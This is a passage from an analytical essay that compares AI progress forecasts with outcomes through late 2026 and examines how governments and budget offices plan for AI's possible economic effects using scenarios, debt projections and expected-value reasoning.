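| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
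| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion ("AI 2027") | About $65 billion |

The revenue figures are annualised, which means that they show what a company would earn in a year at its current pace.

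Todd has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the hype. A scorecard on which nearly everyone was too cautious helps his case. He also didn't choose the questions at random. Many come from that article or from LEAP, whose panel he joined in August 2025, so they tend to cover things that people who follow AI closely thought worth measuring. In his favour, he reports his own misses, and in the two clearest he predicted much slower progress than occurred.

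The scorecard's date also skews its results toward forecasts that were too low. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low by October, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. Todd says his own median forecast for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high.

Nor did everyone underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a different survey about the end of 2025:

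| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect. It was also higher than Todd's forecast for a year later, though he was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel. The forecasts for the other two tests were again too low, but by 13 and 20 points, much less than Todd's 62-point miss on FrontierMath.

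One reason for the large errors is that people tend to add when they should multiply. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, it will reach 12% two years later if it keeps gaining two points every six months, but 64% if it keeps doubling. Todd says he made this mistake and also underestimated the chance that the faster progress of 2024 would continue.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

The largest surprise was in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions, each with a prize of $1 million, and until 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. According to Todd, over 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed in December 2024, and their median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of this kind in about 2054.

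LEAP's experts expected it much sooner. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 of them in August and September 2025, counting any solution that AI substantially helped to produce. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, and a 60% chance by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues.

The event LEAP asked about happened about a year later, in September 2026, when an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after it learned of a method he and a colleague were using. OpenAI denies this. The dispute affects who deserves credit but not the answer to LEAP's question, because AI gave substantial help on either account.

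A single event can't show that a 20% forecast was wrong, since events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But the forecast covered more than five years, so it averages about 4% a year, and most experts would presumably have put the later years higher than the first. Todd had given it only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, or about 3% a year. So seeing it happen this soon was more surprising than seeing a 20% chance come true, even to people with high expectations. By October, Todd adds, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

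A forecasting question's rules can hide such a change for years. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

### Does a good record on AI carry over to the economy?

People who predicted AI's abilities well have earned some trust in their forecasts of its future abilities, but it is much less clear that they have earned any in their forecasts of GDP.

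In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their views of long-run risks. It didn't report the same test for growth, but growth above 15% before 2100 would, like those risks, be distant and unprecedented.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reaches a similar conclusion from one forecaster's record. In 2021 Kokotajlo, later the lead author of "AI 2027", wrote the essay "What 2026 Looks Like". He correctly predicted that chatbots would start to reason by writing notes to themselves and then become agents, and he was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, such as a Christian one. Nardo thinks that forecasters like Kokotajlo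 succeeded by assuming that straight lines on graphs would continue, and that this method works badly for politics, culture and the economy.

GDP, however, does have a straight-line trend, and it favours the sceptics. Extending it gives US growth of about 2% a year. That trend has held so far, even as AI's abilities have kept improving along a trend that would produce extremely capable machines within a few years. People who expect transformative AI need an economic argument for why those abilities will eventually raise growth above 2%, and not just a good record on benchmarks.

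In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly. He means that AI's capabilities grow quickly, but companies are slow to deploy them because they have to go from city to city and deal with one regulation after another. If he is right, a forecaster could have been badly wrong about how fast capabilities would improve and still be right about how fast they would be deployed.

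The figures for work partly support the comparison. AI was used for 5.7% of work tasks, compared with a forecast of 4%. If AI makes people 25% more productive on those tasks, as in Bick and colleagues' calculation, the extra 1.7 percentage points would produce a one-time increase in output of about 0.4%. AI use therefore exceeded the forecast by more than 40%, but the effect on GDP would be hard to detect.

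OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year is equivalent to about a third of 1% of US output, and some of it comes from customers abroad. Even $225 billion would be only about three quarters of 1%. Superforecasters could therefore badly underestimate the industry without missing anything large in the national accounts, although revenue doesn't capture everything customers gain from AI.

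### Growth in late 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, or about 3.2% over the two together, close to the average since 1947. The third quarter was strong but had a recent precedent. Growth was also at least 4.0% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the result of *What will be the US annual real GDP growth rate* (2025), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open.

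The Federal Reserve expected modest growth in 2026. Its median projection for real GDP growth that year rose from 1.8% in September 2025 to 2.3% in December, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be the Federal Reserve's median projection for real GDP change* (2025). That three-month revision is almost as large as the 0.68 points a year that Aghion and Bunel expect from AI, so an effect of that size would be very hard to pick out in a single year's figures.

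Productivity has been unremarkable too, with TFP growth of 0.8% in 2025, slightly below the average since 2019.

None of the three views is in trouble, because none of them clearly predicted anything else for this date:

| View | Expected by late 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Near-ordinary growth, however fast AI improves | Near-ordinary growth and very fast improvement |
| Transformative AI | In Anthropic's scenarios, little effect yet, because they only start to diverge in mid-2026 | As expected |
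| Superintelligence | In "AI 2027", faster AI research and high company revenue, but no surge in GDP before the end of 2027 | Progress slightly slower than in the story, revenue higher, no surge in GDP |

Todd had also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and says most other forecasters did too. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence for the normal technology view, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. It does count against the view that highly capable AI would lift growth almost immediately.

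Growth in 2027 may be hard to interpret as well. The macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey saw a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession. Their growth forecast was similar to one that another panel of professional forecasters gave a month earlier, according to Econbrowser. The largest cloud companies plan to invest $500 billion more in 2027 than in 2026, which is about 1.6% of US output. Even after imported chips are subtracted, this spending could add noticeably to growth before anyone uses the new data centres.

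A strong year for GDP could come from building AI rather than from using it. GDP could also fall while AI kept improving, if companies stopped financing one another's purchases. Econbrowser cites the economist Torsten Slok, who counts about $700 billion in corporate commitments linked to the chipmaker Nvidia alone, some of them from companies with such arrangements. TFP would be a better guide than GDP in either case, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics won't have a full year's figure for 2027 until 2028.

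## How governments and companies plan with these categories

Governments have to write budgets and laws long before anyone can tell from productivity figures which forecasts about AI are right. Some officials plan around a single growth forecast, while others write several scenarios and test their policies against each.

### The US budget office's allowance for AI

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes the projections that Congress uses when it debates taxes and spending. CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to raise productivity growth slightly. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts the effect at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036. CBO expects GDP growth of 1.8% a year over that period, while the White House expects 3.0%.

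The 0.1 points are extra TFP growth in businesses outside farming, which make up about three quarters of the economy. That is roughly 0.075 points for the whole economy, almost the same as Acemoglu's forecast. The main US budget projection therefore uses one of the lowest published estimates of AI's effect. CBO hasn't published a figure for later decades, although its debt projections run to 2056.

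In those projections, federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much lower it would be if AI raised growth by more than CBO assumes:

| Extra TFP growth per year | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 175% of GDP |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% |
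| 0.5 points | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 126% |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from capital only | 126% |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 81% |

In the second row, GDP is about 16% larger after 30 years, and faster growth cancels about half of the projected rise in debt. But who gets the gains can matter as much as their size. Rich people pay higher tax rates, so debt falls further when they get all the extra income. The government taxes capital more lightly, though, and Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of 15% on capital income from AI, compared with 25.9% on the richest fifth's income in general. If all the extra income goes to owners of capital, doubling the boost to growth therefore doesn't reduce the debt any further.

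Much of the improvement may also never happen. In the second row, 30 of the 39 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Social Security pensions, for example, rise only with prices once a person has retired, so pensioners would fall further behind workers in a boom. Dynan and colleagues point out that Congress has usually kept taxes and many kinds of spending roughly stable relative to GDP. If Congress did so again, it would spend much of the gain.

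CBO's own 2025 calculation was slightly more favourable. With an extra 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth, debt in 2055 would be 113% of GDP instead of 156%, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025).

Studies of the next ten years also find that AI could greatly improve public finances under certain conditions. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, assumed labour productivity growth of 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the past decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that this faster growth would cut the 2035 deficit from 6.2% of GDP to 3.7% if the economy stayed at full employment. According to Fortune (2026), reversing the rise in debt would also require the government to give no support to workers whom AI displaces.

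*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) finds that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. More than half of this reduction could disappear if AI also lengthened lives, put people out of work, moved income from wages to capital, raised interest rates and started an arms race.

Even the fastest scenario in the table adds only 1 point a year to TFP growth, so it is little help in estimating the budget in an economy that grows by 10% or more.

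### Scenarios without probabilities

Other planners avoid choosing one number. For the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four possible levels of AI capability in 2030:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
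| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, with little supervision |

They consider all four plausible and give no probabilities. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict AI progress.

The four scenarios rest on evidence that ends in October 2025. The one in which progress stalls has already become hard to believe, because AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, which avoids false precision but also means that nobody has to lower the odds of a stall as new evidence arrives. A reader who weighted all four equally would still put 25% on a plateau that AI has passed in at least some fields.

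The OECD scenarios cover capability only, so a finance ministry can't use them to look up a growth rate.

The British government's scenarios are broader. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats AI capability, adoption, job losses, security, access to models and international cooperation as separate uncertainties. An earlier version combined adoption with job losses, but the new one separates them because people could use AI widely without losing their jobs to it.

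To arrive at a handful of futures, the office started in 2023 with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, and experts then voted for five of the remaining 13. The 2026 edition also has five scenarios. AI progress slows in two of them, but firms adopt AI much more widely in one than in the other.

Only one of the five scenarios has AI outperforming experts at virtually all cognitive work, and it includes substantial growth and widespread job losses. None of the five combines AI this capable with slow diffusion. The office says the real future may mix elements from several scenarios, but a department that tests its plans only against the published ones could easily miss this combination.

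The Government Office for Science also doesn't say how likely its scenarios are, and it assumes that the British government does nothing in response to the changes they describe. This assumption is sensible for testing policies but makes the scenarios poor forecasts, since a government facing mass unemployment would probably act.

### Resilience or a new tax system

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to build resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. They recommend protecting the free press and fair labour markets, hiring more technical experts, requiring companies to report incidents, and helping software developers use AI to find security flaws before attackers do. They call these "no regret" policies because each would help however AI develops. To speed up AI's benefits, they suggest investing in things that become more valuable as automation spreads,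 such as worker training, open government data and a reliable electricity grid.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour some policies that would be riskier if superintelligence were near, including open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Open models stop a few companies from controlling the technology, but nobody could withdraw a dangerous one once people had downloaded it. The two researchers therefore recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

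Proposals for a rapid transition focus on income. Dynan and colleagues report that Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood proposed a universal basic income financed by taxes on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood expect nearly all income to go to owners of capital eventually. A tax on wages would then raise very little, but a consumption tax would still raise money when those owners spent their income. Amodei has argued for well-designed progressive taxes and warned billionaires who oppose them that "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob."

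The timing of such a policy matters because of its cost. Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, about nine tenths of all federal revenue in 2026. That is about a sixth of today's GDP but would be about a ninth in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030. Introducing the payment now would require enormous tax rises, and if AI's effects turned out to be small, the extra output would never arrive to help pay for it.

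Narayanan and Kapoor warn against compromise between worldviews. Their warning applies to open models, which a government can't both encourage and ban. It applies less to economic policy, because better unemployment insurance is useful whether AI displaces workers over three years or thirty.

Dynan and colleagues suggest that the government start with limited help for displaced workers or a modest purchase of shares for a public fund, then expand these programmes if necessary. It could also pass laws that take effect automatically, for example if unemployment stays above a set level.

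Sarma and colleagues are more willing to wait until the effects are visible before making policy for workers. Dynan and colleagues point out that much of the policy debate about the "China shock", the loss of American jobs to Chinese imports, began only after the damage was entrenched. That makes waiting look risky, at least for programmes that take years to set up.

### A policy that pays off only under rapid change

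A made-up example shows how the choice depends on probabilities. Suppose that a government could spend $4 billion on a system to pay and retrain millions of people at short notice. If AI caused sudden mass job losses, the system would prevent $50 billion of harm. Otherwise it would be useless. It is worth building if the chance of sudden job losses is above:

cost ÷ benefit = $4 billion ÷ $50 billion = 8%

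The government could instead spend $0.4 billion on writing the law and testing the software. This would prevent only half the harm, $25 billion, but would be worthwhile if the chance was above 1.6%.

Three advisers put the chance at 1%, 5% and 30%. The table shows each option's expected benefit minus its cost:

| Chance of sudden mass job losses | Full system | Cheap version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$3.5 billion | −$0.15 billion |
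| 5% | −$1.5 billion | +$0.85 billion |
| 30% | +$11 billion | +$7.1 billion |
| 12% (average of the three) | +$2 billion | +$2.6 billion |

Two of the three advisers would reject the full system, so a government that sided with the majority would reject it too. If it trusted all three equally, it would put the chance at 12%. The full system would then be better than nothing, but the cheap version would be better still. The full system is the best choice only if the chance is above 14.4%.

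Treating a single view as certain leads to worse decisions. A government sure that change would be slow wouldn't spend even $0.4 billion, while one sure that it would be rapid would pay up to $50 billion for the full system.

The probability also has to be for the event being planned for, which here is sudden mass job losses. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance on average, but that figure is about what AI will be able to do. If rapid progress had a 50% chance of causing sudden mass job losses, the relevant probability would be 7%, which is too low to justify the cost of the full system, although 14% would be high enough.

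Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation for catastrophic risks from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but there is no similar record of AI catastrophes, so the probabilities are personal judgments that can differ by orders of magnitude. The benefits of a policy are also uncertain, and some restrictions violate people's freedom in ways that are hard to quantify. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions prove wrong.

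The objection is strong when applied to a ban on open models, which could do serious harm if its supporters were mistaken. It matters less for the cheap version of the payment system, where a mistake would cost $0.4 billion. The government would only need to judge whether the probability was above 1.6%, not estimate it precisely. If it refused to estimate the probability at all, it would still be choosing whether to build the system.

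Companies face similar choices with much more money. Sarma and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. This spending alone doesn't show that they expect transformative AI, because a company that thought missing AGI would cost it ten times as much as the investment would need only a 10% chance of AGI to justify it. Many of the biggest investors also make the boldest forecasts, so their forecasts and their spending aren't independent evidence.

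### Problems with the categories

A single label often covers several beliefs that don't have to go together. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* replies to a writer who thinks AI's economic effects so far look like those of a normal technology, but that its cyber and biological risks justify "extraordinary" measures, including limits on what companies can release. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the reply, hold a similar view of the economy but argue against his policies. An official who knew only his view of the economy would probably guess wrong about which policies he supports.

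Writers can also use labels for opinions to sort people into camps. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". They split each camp into strong and weak versions, which separates people who think a transformation is inevitable from those who think it is only likely. But they describe the skeptics as an eclectic group, united by their disbelief that AI can or will meet high expectations. The skeptic camp therefore includes both people who think machines can never be intelligent and people who think hospitals will be slow to buy AI.

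Once people are divided into camps, they start arguing about each other's motives. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some people who warn about AI of wanting regulations that would protect their own companies from competition. Other critics link optimism about AI to an authoritarian ideology. Even if both accusations were true, they wouldn't show how fast AI will raise productivity.

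The people who define the categories can also benefit from them. AI companies gain if investors and officials believe that a transformation is inevitable, and Fisher and Severini argue that this belief also makes companies race to be first. Calling one's own view "normal" helps it by making the alternatives sound abnormal. Even neutral names can influence readers, who may take the middle of three scenarios called modest, substantial and extreme as the forecast, although growth in Anthropic's middle scenario is far above what most economists expect.

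The three archetypes in the RAND review involve a less obvious conflict of interest. Sarma and colleagues disclose that AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. These companies have a large stake in which archetype governments believe, though this doesn't show that the archetypes are biased.

### Why planners still need them

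Without categories, a planner would face hundreds of forecasts with different dates and definitions. Averaging them can give a result that nobody expects. Suppose the economy has a 90% chance of growing by 2% a year and a 10% chance of growing by 15%. The average is 3.3%. A treasury that planned for 3.3% would probably collect less tax than it expected, and would be unprepared for the upheaval that might come with 15%.

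Scenarios keep those two futures separate and show which assumptions belong together. Growth of 15% would probably come with higher interest rates and a larger share of income for capital, so a treasury can't just put a higher growth rate into its existing budget model. Sarma and colleagues recommend using their archetypes to test a plan against several futures rather than to choose one. For that purpose, an economist's camp matters little compared with whether the set includes a future where AI capabilities advance fast but adoption is slow, and whether planners revise or drop scenarios that events have overtaken.
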